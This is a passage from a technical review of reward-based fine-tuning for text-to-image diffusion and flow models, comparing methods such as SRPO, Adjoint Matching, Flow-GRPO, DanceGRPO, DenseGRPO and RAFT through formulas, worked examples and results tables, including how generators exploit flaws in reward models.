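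The full method, SRPO (semantic relative preference optimisation), also changes the reward. It scores each image twice, once with a desirable phrase added to the prompt and once with an undesirable one, and uses the difference as the reward. Suppose a picture of a harbour scores 0.31 as a "realistic photo" and 0.28 as a "CG render", giving a reward of 0.03. If the reward model gives every reddish picture an extra 0.02, making this one reddish raises the scores to 0.33 and 0.30 but leaves the reward at 0.03. The CrossPairs data described earlier removes the same kind of bias when the reward model is trained, rather than when it is used.

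Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with several methods, all against HPSv2.1. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in the evaluation. Five annotators rated the images for each of 500 prompts, and the table shows how often they gave the top mark, "excellent".

| Model | HPSv2.1 score | Excellent realism | Excellent overall | GenEval | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untrained | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% | 0.678 | – |
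| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% | 0.656 | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% | 0.636 | 24 |
| DanceGRPO (policy gradient) | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% | 0.585 | 480 |
| Direct-Align alone | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% | 0.668 | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% | 0.665 | 5.3 |

SRPO greatly improved the human ratings without raising the HPSv2.1 score. Access to the early steps can't be the main reason for the improvement, because Direct-Align has the same access and people rated its images as less realistic than the untrained model's. Most of the gain must come from the difference between the two phrases. Shen and colleagues also steered SRPO towards realism and detail, which were among the qualities the annotators graded, while the other methods optimized the general score. They wrote the ReFL and DRaFT-LV code used in the comparison themselves.

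Part of the effect may resemble ordinary training on photographs. Realism improved further when Shen and colleagues replaced the generated images with real photographs. The method also requires phrases that the reward model has learned. "Painting", which was very common in its training data, worked well, while the rarer "Cyberpunk" produced grid-like artefacts and little overall improvement.

### Whether the gradient makes exploitation easier

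Critics of gradient methods worry that they lead training straight to the reward model's mistakes. Shen and colleagues make a narrower criticism of methods that train only the late steps. These steps control texture and colour, where preference scores have crude biases, such as PickScore's bias towards smooth images. They tested this by using Direct-Align to train against PickScore on three ranges of noise: the earliest quarter, the latest quarter, and the whole range. Annotators compared the three results for 200 prompts and marked the worst as exploited if it looked oversaturated, too smooth or short of detail. Training on the late steps alone led to markedly more exploitation, and training on the whole range still produced a considerable amount. This supports the narrower criticism, but all three models used the reward gradient, so the test doesn't show how a policy gradient would have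 compared.

Clark and colleagues' results also give some support to the broader criticism. Training with DRaFT-LV raised the HPSv2 score by 0.084 when the reward was HPSv2 and by 0.018 when it was PickScore. If both runs had mostly taught the generator what people like, the second should have achieved far more than a fifth of the first's gain. Much of what the generator learned in the first run was therefore probably specific to HPSv2, though this includes legitimate differences in taste between the two sets of annotators as well as errors.

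Unlike those two results, Shen and colleagues' table compares reward gradients with a policy gradient, and at almost equal scores. ReFL and DRaFT-LV, which use the reward's gradient, and DanceGRPO, which uses a policy gradient, all scored between 0.296 and 0.298. If the reward's gradient led to worse exploits, people should have preferred DanceGRPO's images at that score. Instead, DanceGRPO had the lowest share of excellent ratings for realism and did worst on GenEval. Its images were often too glossy, with bright edges around objects. DRaFT-LV, which uses only the last step, lost no realism.

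An earlier comparison by Prabhudesai and colleagues points the same way. They trained Stable Diffusion against HPSv2 with AlignProp and with DDPO, an early policy-gradient method, and collected 500 responses per question from online workers. People preferred AlignProp to DDPO 82% of the time for image quality and 64% of the time for match with the prompt. Against the untrained model, the figures were 79% and 66%. AlignProp had also reached a much higher score than DDPO, so at that stage a higher score still meant better pictures. The researchers name over-optimisation of an imperfect reward as AlignProp's main limitation.

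The concern about the gradient's speed is better supported. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, ReFL and DRaFT-LV reached DanceGRPO's score with 20 to 30 times less computation, and images changed visibly within 30 updates, compared with more than 100 for GRPO. A developer who saves a checkpoint every few hundred updates could miss the useful stage. People need to check gradient training more often, but repeating a run with an earlier stopping point takes little compute, at 16 to 24 GPU-hours per run.

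### Adjoint Matching and the noise schedule

ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp and SRPO have no defined end point. They push the reward up and depend on an extra loss, a small adapter, a modified reward or a short run to limit the damage. Adjoint Matching, which Domingo-Enrich and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead aims at the tilted distribution, the exact solution of the objective with a KL penalty. Each round has four steps:

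1. Generate images with the current model, adding fresh noise at every denoising step and storing the latents.
2. Compute the reward gradient at each finished image and divide it by β.
3. Carry this gradient back along the stored latents, through the frozen reference model, to get a vector gₜ at every time t.
4. Train the model's velocity at each latent towards a corrected version of the reference velocity.

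With pure noise at t = 1, the target in the last step is

v_ref(xₜ) − t / (1 − t) · gₜ

The minus sign is there because the velocity points towards noise and the sampler moves backwards along it. If one number in the reference velocity is 0.40, its gradient is 0.10 and t is 0.5, the target is 0.30, so the sampler moves the corresponding number in the sample up by 0.10 more per unit of time than before. A smaller β makes the gradient larger, which makes the correction larger.

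This differs from ordinary backpropagation through the sampler because the target is already fixed when the weights change. Each denoising step becomes a separate least-squares problem, much like the generator's original training, so the gradient for the weights doesn't have to pass through the whole chain of steps.

The vector gₜ simplifies the exact derivative of the objective, which would also include terms for how the correction changes when the latent moves. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues showed that these terms average to zero at the optimal solution and therefore dropped them. This saves computation and can reduce the randomness of the target. As *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* points out, the result is generally not the true gradient during training, but it preserves the correct optimal solution.

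The noise in the first step has to follow the schedule given earlier, which erases all trace of the seed; otherwise the KL penalty leads to the wrong distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also proved that only this schedule lets a developer change samplers after training. A model trained with it still produces the tilted distribution when the sampler adds no noise, the usual way to run flow models. In a one-dimensional example, training with this schedule gave the correct distribution, while constant noise gave a visibly biased one.

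The schedule also affects which steps training changes. The factor t / (1 − t) is 9 at t = 0.9 and 0.11 at t = 0.1, so the formula magnifies corrections in the early steps that ReFL never trains on directly. But an early latent is so noisy that it has little influence on the finished image, so the gradient that reaches it is also small.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues reported that their method produced more realistic images than earlier methods did. They also reported that the images matched the prompts better and scored higher on preference models not used in training, while remaining varied.

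### Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps and few-step generators

Adjoint Matching still has to simulate a noisy path of many small steps for every training image. Mammadov and colleagues (2026) avoid most of that work by using a flow map, a generator that can jump from any time to any other in one network pass. Developers usually make a flow map by distillation, training a network to reproduce in one jump what an ordinary flow model does in many steps. A flow map can produce an image in one to four passes, so training with it takes little compute.

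In each training round, the flow map jumps from the seed to a random time t, then to a random later point τ on the way to the image, and then to the finished image. The objective is the transport-based one, in which the penalty is the effort of steering away from the original velocity. For the latent at time t, the estimated value is

value = r(image) / β − (t / 2) · ‖ v(x_τ) − v_ref(x_τ) ‖²

The second term estimates the steering cost over the rest of the path by measuring it at one random point and multiplying by the remaining time. This estimate is right on average, so training doesn't need to visit every point. Training moves the velocity in the direction given by the gradient of this value with respect to the latent, while a second loss keeps the long jumps consistent with the new velocity.

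Mammadov and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, backpropagating the score through the one-jump image, but it failed. The jump learned to produce high-scoring images while the underlying velocity hardly changed. Because the steering penalty measures only the velocity, the model could raise the reward with little increase in the penalty. No improvement to the reward model could fix this form of exploitation, because the flaw was in the penalty.

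The large image experiments also used a simplified gradient. The reward gradient at the finished image was applied directly to the latent at time t, without being carried back through the jump. This gave higher scores and more varied images than the exact gradient. However, the proof that training ends at the optimal solution covers only the exact gradient, so the practical method has weaker theoretical support than the result in the paper's title.

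Each method trained TiM, a text-to-image flow map, against HPSv2 for about 48 GPU-hours. The last column measures how much the images for a prompt differ from one another.

| Model | Denoising steps | HPSv2 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4 | 0.255 | 21.06 | 0.67 | 0.426 |
| Untrained | 50 | 0.274 | 21.58 | 1.00 | 0.281 |
| Flow-GRPO | 50 | 0.303 | 22.06 | 1.21 | 0.250 |
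| Adjoint Matching | 50 | 0.357 | 22.75 | 1.38 | 0.210 |
| Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps | 1 | 0.347 | 22.31 | 1.07 | 0.325 |
| Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps | 4 | 0.401 | 22.97 | 1.38 | 0.250 |
| Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps | 50 | 0.398 | 22.87 | 1.42 | 0.217 |

After training, the model scored higher on all three measures with one step than it had with 50 steps before training, and it did about as well with four steps as with 50. A developer therefore gets a better-scoring model that takes much less compute to run, without a separate distillation stage after reward training.

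The new method matched Flow-GRPO's best HPSv2 score with 280 times less computation, and Adjoint Matching's with 47 times less. The first figure is so large mostly because Flow-GRPO, which doesn't use the reward gradient, had learned little within this budget. The comparison with Adjoint Matching is a better measure of what flow maps contribute, since both methods use the gradient. Neither figure includes the computation needed to make the flow map. A developer who already offers a few-step generator has done that computation, but one who starts from an ordinary flow model has to do it before saving any.

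Researchers are also adapting reward training to few-step generators. *Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2026) proposes moving a one-step model's outputs towards higher reward in stages, with a transport penalty at each stage to limit large shifts. Its supporting theorem requires a target distribution with a single smooth peak, which real preference scores generally don't produce.

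The table also gives some evidence of exploitation. At 50 steps, the new method gained 4.3 times as much as Flow-GRPO in HPSv2, but only 2.7 times as much in PickScore and twice as much in ImageReward. The further training raised the chosen score, the less of that increase appeared in other preference models' scores. Mammadov and colleagues saw a clearer case on ImageNet, where the generator works from object categories instead of written prompts. Their one-step model beat VFM, another flow-map method, on the training reward by 0.319 to 0.307, but VFM scored higher on both PickScore and ImageReward. Variety fell by almost half in that experiment, from 0.84 for the untrained model at 250 steps to 0.46. All of these scores were computed automatically, so we don't know whether people would prefer the model with the higher training reward.

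## Treating image generation as a sequence of decisions

The methods in the previous section need a reward with a gradient, but many useful rewards have none. For example, an object detector that checks for four giraffes outputs a count, and software that reads the lettering in a picture outputs a string of letters. Policy gradient methods can train on such rewards because they need only the reward's value.

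### Denoising steps with known probabilities

In May 2023, two groups published the same workaround for not having the likelihood of a finished image. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced their method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) combined the workaround with a KL penalty in *DPOK*.

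Both methods rely on the fresh noise that older diffusion models usually add at every denoising step. The network computes a mean m from the current latent, and the sampler draws the next latent from a Gaussian around m with a fixed standard deviation s. The density of a Gaussian has a simple formula, so we can compute the exact likelihood of each step, though not of the finished image. Denoising is then a sequence of decisions in the reinforcement learning sense. Each decision is the choice of the next latent, and the only reward comes at the end, when the reward model scores the image.

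Training should raise the average score. Changing the weights changes this average only by making some denoising paths more likely and others less so. Since the derivative of a probability p equals p times the derivative of log p, the gradient is an average over paths that the generator itself has sampled:

gradient = average of r(image, c) · Σ ∇ log p( next latent | current latent, t, c )

The sum runs over the denoising steps, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the generator's weights. The score r only multiplies the sum, so its derivative does not appear in the formula.

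For a Gaussian step, the gradient of the log-probability is (next latent − m) / s² times the gradient of m. Suppose the mean for one number in the latent was 0.30 and the sampler drew 0.38. Training moves the mean up towards 0.38 if the image scores well and down if it scores badly. One image can't show whether the extra 0.08 helped. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, a 512 by 512 pixel image has a latent of 65,536 numbers, so with ten noisy steps, a single score reflects 655,360 random draws. The useful direction emerges only as an average over many images, which is why policy gradients need so many more images than reward gradients do.

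Subtracting the typical score for a prompt from r makes this average much less noisy without changing its expected value. Without this subtraction, if every score were positive, training would raise the probability of every sampled path, including the bad ones. Black and colleagues kept a running mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt and used them to centre and scale new scores.

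Stable Diffusion 1.4 was first trained with the JPEG file size of its pictures as the reward, a property that captions rarely mention. The model made files smaller by removing backgrounds and smoothing what was left, and larger by adding fine noise and sharp edges. With an aesthetic score as the reward, it turned realistic animals into artistic drawings. In another experiment, a vision-language model described each picture in words, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities. Before this training, the model had never managed "a dolphin riding a bike", so that prompt alone would have given no signal, but its pictures for the prompt improved through training on the others. Zhang and Liu later found the same kind of transfer for spatial relations.

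Most of these pictures also became more cartoon-like, although the reward was not designed to encourage this. Black and colleagues suggest that this happened either because animals doing household chores appear mostly in illustrations in the original training data, or because the vision-language model recognises simple drawings more easily. Instead of using a KL penalty, they inspected the images and chose the last checkpoint before they began to deteriorate.

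Fan and colleagues penalised the sum of the KL divergences at each step along the path. They proved that this sum is never smaller than the divergence between the finished images, so penalising it also limits how far the finished images can move.

DPOK used ImageReward as the reward to train a LoRA adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one prompt at a time. For "Four roses", the original model tended to draw whiskey, because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. Training raised the average score from −0.52 to 1.12 and produced flowers. On four other prompts, such as "A green colored rabbit", eight raters generally preferred the results to those of a model trained on 20,000 scored images made in advance. Training on 183 prompts at once raised the average ImageReward score from 0.13 to 0.58 and barely changed an aesthetic score. Both 2023 methods worked, but on sets of prompts far narrower than what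 users send.

### A random sampler for flow models

Flow models don't fit this scheme because their ordinary sampler adds no noise after the seed. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces this sampler during training with the noisy one mentioned earlier, which produces the same distribution of latents at every time t.

The network's velocity v already contains an estimate of the noise in the current latent, n = xₜ + (1 − t) · v. For a step that reduces t by h, the new sampler computes

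next latent = xₜ − h · v − h · ( σ² / 2t ) · n + σ · √h · ε

The first two terms are the ordinary step. The third removes some of the estimated old noise to compensate for the fresh Gaussian noise ε added by the last term. Everything except the last term is the mean m, and the standard deviation is σ√h, so each step again samples from a Gaussian with a known density. Liu and colleagues set σ = a · √( t / (1 − t) ), with a = 0.7.

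At t = 0.5 and h = 0.1, for example, σ is 0.7. An ordinary step would leave the noise with a weight of 0.40. The correction reduces this to 0.351, and the sampler adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.221. The old and fresh noise combine to √(0.351² + 0.221²) = 0.415, slightly more than the intended 0.40. The two samplers match exactly only for infinitely small steps. The excess would be less than 0.001 per step if the steps were a quarter as long, but it accumulates over ten long steps. This probably explains much of the leftover noise that Savani and colleagues saw in the finished images. Their own sampler reduces the old noise to √(0.40² − s²), where s is the standard deviation of the fresh noise, so the total is exactly 0.40. This sampler substantially improved training for both Flow-GRPO and their own method.

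The amount of noise matters because the model learns by comparing different outcomes. When Liu and colleagues trained a model to render text, a = 0.1 gave too little variety and slow progress. Results improved as a rose to 0.7, but were no better at 1.0. Above 1.0, the images became so poor that every reward was zero and training failed. DiffusionNFT, covered in the next section, avoids the noisy sampler.

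### From scores to weight updates

For each prompt, Flow-GRPO generates a group of 24 images. It subtracts the group's mean score from each image's score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the image's advantage. All ten denoising steps of an image receive the same advantage.

GRPO comes from training language models, where it was appealing because it needs no second network to predict the typical score. It also suits large prompt sets better than DDPO's running averages do. With 10,000 prompts and a few hundred images per round, most prompts come up so rarely that their running averages would be out of date, while GRPO computes a new average from each group.

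Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns nearly identical scores into large advantages. For example, four images with scores of 0.271, 0.272, 0.273 and 0.274 have a mean of 0.2725 and a standard deviation of 0.00112, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 give the same advantages, although the gaps between them are fifty times as large, so a trivial difference in scores changes the weights as strongly as a clear one.

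Some implementations, including Flow-GRPO's own code, divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, although Flow-GRPO's published formula uses the group's. If these two groups were the entire batch, its standard deviation would be about 0.040:

| Scores | Advantages, dividing by the group's deviation | Advantages, dividing by the batch's deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.271, 0.272, 0.273, 0.274 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.04, −0.01, 0.01, 0.04 |
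| 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.90, −0.63, 0.63, 1.90 |

The trivial group now has almost no influence. The drawback is that prompts whose images differ by small but real amounts also contribute little. (Pref-GRPO, which belongs with the defences against reward exploitation, replaces the scores with comparisons between pairs of images.)

Generating images is expensive, so developers usually make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the images come from a slightly outdated model. To correct for this, GRPO computes a ratio ρ for every step, the probability of that step under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that made the image. The quantity to maximise is

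min( ρ · A, clip( ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ ) · A )

where A is the advantage and clip keeps ρ within a small distance δ of 1. If A is positive, an image stops contributing to the gradient of a step once ρ exceeds 1 + δ, and if A is negative, it stops once ρ falls below 1 − δ. No single batch can therefore move the model very far. Black and colleagues, who had already used this clipping in DDPO, needed δ = 0.0001, much smaller than is usual in reinforcement learning.

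The last part is the KL penalty. Both models' steps are Gaussians with the same standard deviation, so the divergence for each step depends only on how far apart their velocities are:

KL per step = ( h / 2 ) · ( 1/σ + σ(1 − t) / 2t )² · ‖ v − v_ref ‖²

With a = 0.7 and ten steps, the factor in front of the squared difference is about 0.018 at t = 0.9, 0.16 at t = 0.5 and 1.4 at t = 0.1. The same change in velocity therefore adds about 80 times as much to the penalty late in denoising as early on. The sampler adds little noise in the late steps, so even a small shift makes the two models easy to tell apart. As a result, the generator can change a picture's layout much more freely than its texture. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and to 0.01 for PickScore.

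### Training on rough images

Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps for training images and 40 for ordinary use. The ten-step images have blurred details and shifted colours, but the update depends only on which images in a group are better than the others, and this is still visible in rough versions. In tests without the KL penalty, cutting the steps from 40 to 10 made training more than four times as fast and did not lower the final reward. Using 5 steps brought no consistent further gain and sometimes slowed training.

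This shortcut assumes that an image that is better at ten steps would also be better at forty. That seems safe when the score depends on the number of giraffes. It is less obviously safe for a preference score that responds to fine texture, though Liu and colleagues found no loss with PickScore either.

### What Flow-GRPO achieved

The experiments trained LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 24 GPUs, with a separate model for each reward.

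| Training reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval's detector | GenEval, overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| GenEval's detector | Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| GenEval's detector | Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| GenEval's detector | Two coloured objects | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Text-reading software | Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| PickScore | PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |

For comparison, GPT-4o, a commercial model that could also generate images, scored 0.84 on GenEval. The text figure gives partial credit for misspelled phrases. It is one minus the number of wrong characters divided by the length of the phrase, so a sign that reads "OPEM" instead of "OPEN" still gets 0.75. When Zhang and Liu counted only exact spellings, the figure was 64%. Their pass@k analysis, described earlier, is also a reason for caution about the GenEval gain.

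Some of the learning carried over to new material. In a run that left 20 types of object out of training, the GenEval score on those objects rose from 0.64 to 0.90. A model trained to draw two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relations, the score for two-dimensional spatial relations almost doubled, from 0.285 to 0.545. The score for texture, which GenEval doesn't reward, fell from 0.734 to 0.724.

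The KL penalty largely prevented training from degrading the images. Training on GenEval's reward reached 0.95 with or without the penalty, but took longer with it. On a separate set of prompts, a measure of visible distortion, where higher is better, fell from 4.07 before training to 4.01 with the penalty and 2.77 without it.

### What DanceGRPO adds

In the same month, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) published almost the same idea in *DanceGRPO*. They wrote the random sampler in a form that covers both older diffusion models and flow models, and applied it to video as well as images. By March 2026, the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* listed applications in 3D generation, speech enhancement and robot control.

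Unlike Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO starts all images for a prompt from the same seed, so they differ only through the noise that the sampler adds later. This keeps a lucky seed from making poor decisions look good. In the video experiments, different seeds led to reward exploitation and unstable training. DanceGRPO also differs in using a random 60% of the denoising steps for each update, which worked about as well as using them all. The first 30% of the steps contributed most, but training on those alone gave worse results, presumably because the model also has to learn how to finish a picture.

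Xue and colleagues left out the KL penalty because they saw little difference without it. Different rewards may explain why this seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' results. An object detector doesn't measure whether a picture is ugly, so a model trained on it alone can ruin the picture without lowering its reward, while a preference score offers at least some protection. The penalty was still useful with PickScore, where Liu and colleagues found that images from different seeds became nearly identical without it.

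To combine several reward models, Xue and colleagues compute an advantage from each and add these up. This avoids having to choose weights for scores on different scales. They needed a second score for FLUX.1-dev:

| Model | HPSv2.1 | CLIP | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untrained | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| Trained on HPSv2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| Trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

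With HPSv2.1 alone, the pictures looked oily and matched their prompts less well. When Shen and colleagues later trained the same generator with DanceGRPO against HPSv2.1, its GenEval score also fell by almost 0.1, so this side effect is probably real. Adding CLIP reversed the fall but reduced the HPSv2.1 gain by a little over two-fifths.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DanceGRPO raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.239 to 0.365, while ReFL reached 0.357 and DDPO 0.297. A policy gradient can therefore match a reward gradient on the final score, though Shen and colleagues found that it requires much more computation. In Xue and colleagues' tests, DDPO's objective always diverged on flow models, and they describe it as unstable with more than about 100 prompts.

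Xue and colleagues also tried generating 16, 64 or 256 images per prompt and training on only the best eight and the worst eight. Larger pools made the reward rise faster per update, because the best and worst images differed more. They left this selection step optional, since generating 256 images to use 16 is wasteful unless sampling takes little compute.

### Crediting individual steps

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO give all trained steps of an image the same advantage, so several later methods try to separate helpful steps from harmful ones. Some also reduce the computation required.

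MixGRPO (2025) adds noise during sampling and trains the model only within a short window of consecutive denoising steps. The remaining steps use the ordinary noise-free sampler and need no gradient. The window starts at the early steps and moves towards the later ones as training goes on. With 25 denoising steps and a window of four, each update trains on 16% of the steps, compared with 60% in DanceGRPO. MixGRPO reports that this nearly halved training time relative to DanceGRPO.

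TempFlow-GRPO (2025) limits the randomness to a single step, called the branching point. The sampler runs without noise up to that step, makes several noisy versions there, and finishes each one without noise. Any difference between the final scores must come from that step, so a reward model for finished images is enough to judge it. The method also makes larger updates at steps where the sampler adds more noise. *DenseGRPO* criticizes the method for still training a step on the score of the whole image. This objection is weaker if the method compares only images from the same branching point, because subtracting their average score removes whatever the earlier steps contributed. The more practical drawback is that the method needs several finished images for each step it judges.

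DenseGRPO and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO (Savani et al.) measure each step's contribution along a single path. They use the latents before and after a step to estimate the finished image's score, and the step's gain is the change in that estimate. If the estimates along a path are 0.60, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.90, the three steps' gains are 0.15, −0.05 and 0.20. Flow-GRPO would reinforce all three steps if the final score of 0.90 were above the group's average, while these two methods would give the middle step less credit or discourage it. The gains add up to the total improvement, 0.30, so raising them also raises the final score.

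This works only if the estimates are good, so both methods finish the picture from every intermediate latent without adding noise. Savani and colleagues use five further denoising steps because one to three gave unreliable scores and more than five hardly helped. The DenseGRPO team takes all the remaining steps. When they predicted the clean image in a single step instead, the poor step-level credit led to worse results than plain Flow-GRPO, which doesn't assign credit to individual steps.

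The two methods scale their gains differently. Savani and colleagues divide every gain by a single standard deviation, computed over all images and steps, so the large early gains stay large. When they scaled each step separately, tiny differences at late steps became large advantages, as in the example with the four close scores, and learning slowed. DenseGRPO also scales each step separately but still gets good results, so it isn't clear how much this choice matters in general.

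DenseGRPO also adjusts the sampler's noise. With Flow-GRPO's setting of a = 0.7, the score of almost every sampled path fell at one of the last steps, because the sampler added more noise there than the remaining steps could remove. A model learns little from a step where nearly all paths get worse, so DenseGRPO raises the noise at steps where gains and losses are roughly balanced and lowers it where they aren't.

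| Training reward | Measure | Flow-GRPO | DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | PickScore (training reward) | 23.31 | 24.64 |
| PickScore | ImageReward | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| PickScore | Freedom from distortion | 4.22 | 4.06 |
| GenEval's detector | GenEval (training reward) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GenEval's detector | ImageReward | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| GenEval's detector | Freedom from distortion | 4.01 | 3.83 |

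DenseGRPO is clearly better at raising the training reward. When that reward is PickScore, some of the gain carries over to ImageReward, but the images also contain slightly more distortion. With GenEval's reward, the gain on the benchmark is small and image quality falls. The researchers report slight reward exploitation on some tasks. A more efficient optimiser sooner reaches the point where a higher score no longer reliably indicates a better image, so it needs closer monitoring.

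Savani and colleagues' results are more modest. Their method learned faster than Flow-GRPO with every reward model they tried and ended with a higher score in three of four settings. After training on PickScore, the model scored 0.71 on GenEval, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO. GenEval was not the reward, so this gain is less likely to come from reward exploitation, but a lead of 0.03 could easily change with another training seed.

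Both methods assume that a good step raises the estimated score immediately, so a step that makes the picture look worse but makes a later improvement possible would lose credit. Savani and colleagues tested a version that gave each step partial credit for later gains, and it did no better than the simpler version.

### Why step counts are hard to compare

Papers usually plot the reward against the number of training steps, but the amount of computation per step can vary greatly. On the same hardware and settings, 20 training steps of DenseGRPO took 11 GPU-hours with one-step predictions, 13 with two-step predictions and 19 with full predictions. Full predictions therefore used over 70% more GPU time than one-step predictions, a difference that doesn't appear in a plot against training steps. They take longer because they finish the picture from every intermediate latent. With ten denoising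 steps per image, this adds around 50 network runs to the ten that made the image.

The size of a round differs as well. DDPO generates 256 images per round at 50 denoising steps, then makes up to four updates. DanceGRPO generates 384 images per round, at 50 steps for Stable Diffusion or 25 for FLUX.1-dev, whose network is far larger. "Steps" can also refer to denoising steps, and Flow-GRPO uses 10 of these during training and 40 when the trained model is used.

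GPU-hours are a better measure if they include the time spent running the reward model. Savani and colleagues used eight GPUs for training and needed another eight to run their reward model, UnifiedReward. When they plotted their results against elapsed time, their method kept its advantage in three of the four settings despite the extra denoising.

Classifier-free guidance adds another difference. Black and colleagues found that training only the network's prediction for the prompt, then applying guidance as usual, quickly ruined the images, probably because the guidance scale no longer suited the changed model. They instead trained the combined, guided prediction, which requires two network runs per step and roughly doubles the memory needed. Xue and colleagues therefore switch guidance off for models such as FLUX.1-dev that make good images without it.

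Training can even provide much of the benefit of guidance. Without guidance, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.28 on GenEval. After training on PickScore, it scored 0.60 without guidance in Savani and colleagues' experiments, close to the 0.63 that the untrained model scores with guidance. The trained model also needs half as many network runs per image as the untrained model with guidance. A paper that trains and tests without guidance can therefore report a large gain over a starting point that nobody would use in practice.

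### Generators that produce tokens

Token-by-token generators need no special sampler because they already choose each token at random from explicit probabilities. GRPO therefore applies almost exactly as it does to a language model. If an update raises the probability of a sampled token from 0.10 to 0.12, the ratio ρ for that token is 1.2. The KL penalty compares the two models' next-token probabilities without a Gaussian approximation.

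*Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025), a survey, describes three early examples. SimpleAR combines GRPO with ordinary fine-tuning on chosen examples. ReasonGen-R1 and T2I-R1 have the model write out its reasoning before it draws. T2I-R1 starts from Janus-Pro, a model that can interpret and generate images and that scored 0.80 on GenEval in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Given the prompt "the animal on Australia's one-dollar coin", the model would write that the picture should show kangaroos and describe the scene, then generate the image tokens. GRPO trains the text and the image together, so a high score makes both the plan and its execution more likely. Diffusion models usually receive the prompt from a separate text encoder, so the same training can't improve a written plan unless the developer adds a language model.

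T2I-R1 reports improvements over Janus-Pro of 13% on T2I-CompBench and 19% on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require world knowledge. These figures combine the effects of planning and reinforcement learning.

Assigning credit is harder for tokens than for denoising steps. A picture of 729 tokens gets one score, and every token receives the same advantage. Many tokens, such as patches of plain sky, appear in good and bad images alike, so one image pushes their probability up while another pushes it down. *Learning What to Trust* (2025) credits STAGE, a method for token-based generators, with reducing these contradictory gradients. STAGE also addresses sudden changes in how random the model's choices are (unstable entropy). Choices that are too random produce incoherent images, while choices that are too predictable make all the images in a group look the same, which leaves GRPO with no differences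 to learn from.

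## Retraining on images the reward model has sorted

The generator's original training loss needs only a finished image and its caption. A developer can keep that loss and use the reward model to choose which images to train on and how much weight to give each. The first methods of this kind, from 2023, had mixed results. Two methods from 2025 reach the scores of Flow-GRPO, the policy-gradient method, with much less computation.

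### Keeping the best images

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) turns best-of-n filtering into a training method. In each round, the generator makes K images for every prompt in a batch, the reward model scores them, and the generator trains on the highest-scoring image for each prompt with its ordinary loss. The next round starts from the updated generator. Only the ranking of the images matters, so rescaling the scores changes nothing. Generation, scoring and training are separate stages, so the developer can load one model at a time.

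Dong and colleagues describe this as learning repeatedly from the best-of-K filter. If one image from the original generator scores below some level with probability u, the best of K does so with probability uᴷ. If the generator then copied the winners perfectly, the best of K of its new images would score below that level with probability u to the power K². After R rounds, its ordinary output would match the best of Kᴿ original images. With K = 8, three rounds would amount to choosing the best of 512. Real networks copy less exactly, but a few rounds are enough to bring out a reward model's mistakes. This may be why RAFT got worse with every round in the human comparison with ReFL.

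RAFT did better in a much easier test run by its inventors. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 256 by 256 pixels because it makes poor pictures at that size. The prompts were ten category names, such as "frog" and "truck", and the reward was an aesthetic score. The score rose from 4.63 to 6.14 after 8.4 minutes on one GPU. DDPO, the early policy-gradient method, needed 415 minutes to reach similar scores.

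The images can come from a different generator than the one being trained. In an experiment with language models, Dong and colleagues trained a small model on the best outputs of a larger one, and the small model's average reward rose from −1.23 to 0.74. Training it on its own best outputs raised the reward only to 0.21. A developer with image generators of several sizes could likewise use the largest to make training images for the others.

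### Weighting images by their scores

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, kept every image rather than only the winner, and multiplied each image's loss by its score. People had marked about 27,500 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 as good or bad matches for prompts such as "two green dogs on the table", and a small network learned to predict these marks on a scale from roughly 0 to 1. Wen, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Large Vision-Language Models*, also weighted each image's loss, but by the number of questions about the image that a vision-language model answered correctly.

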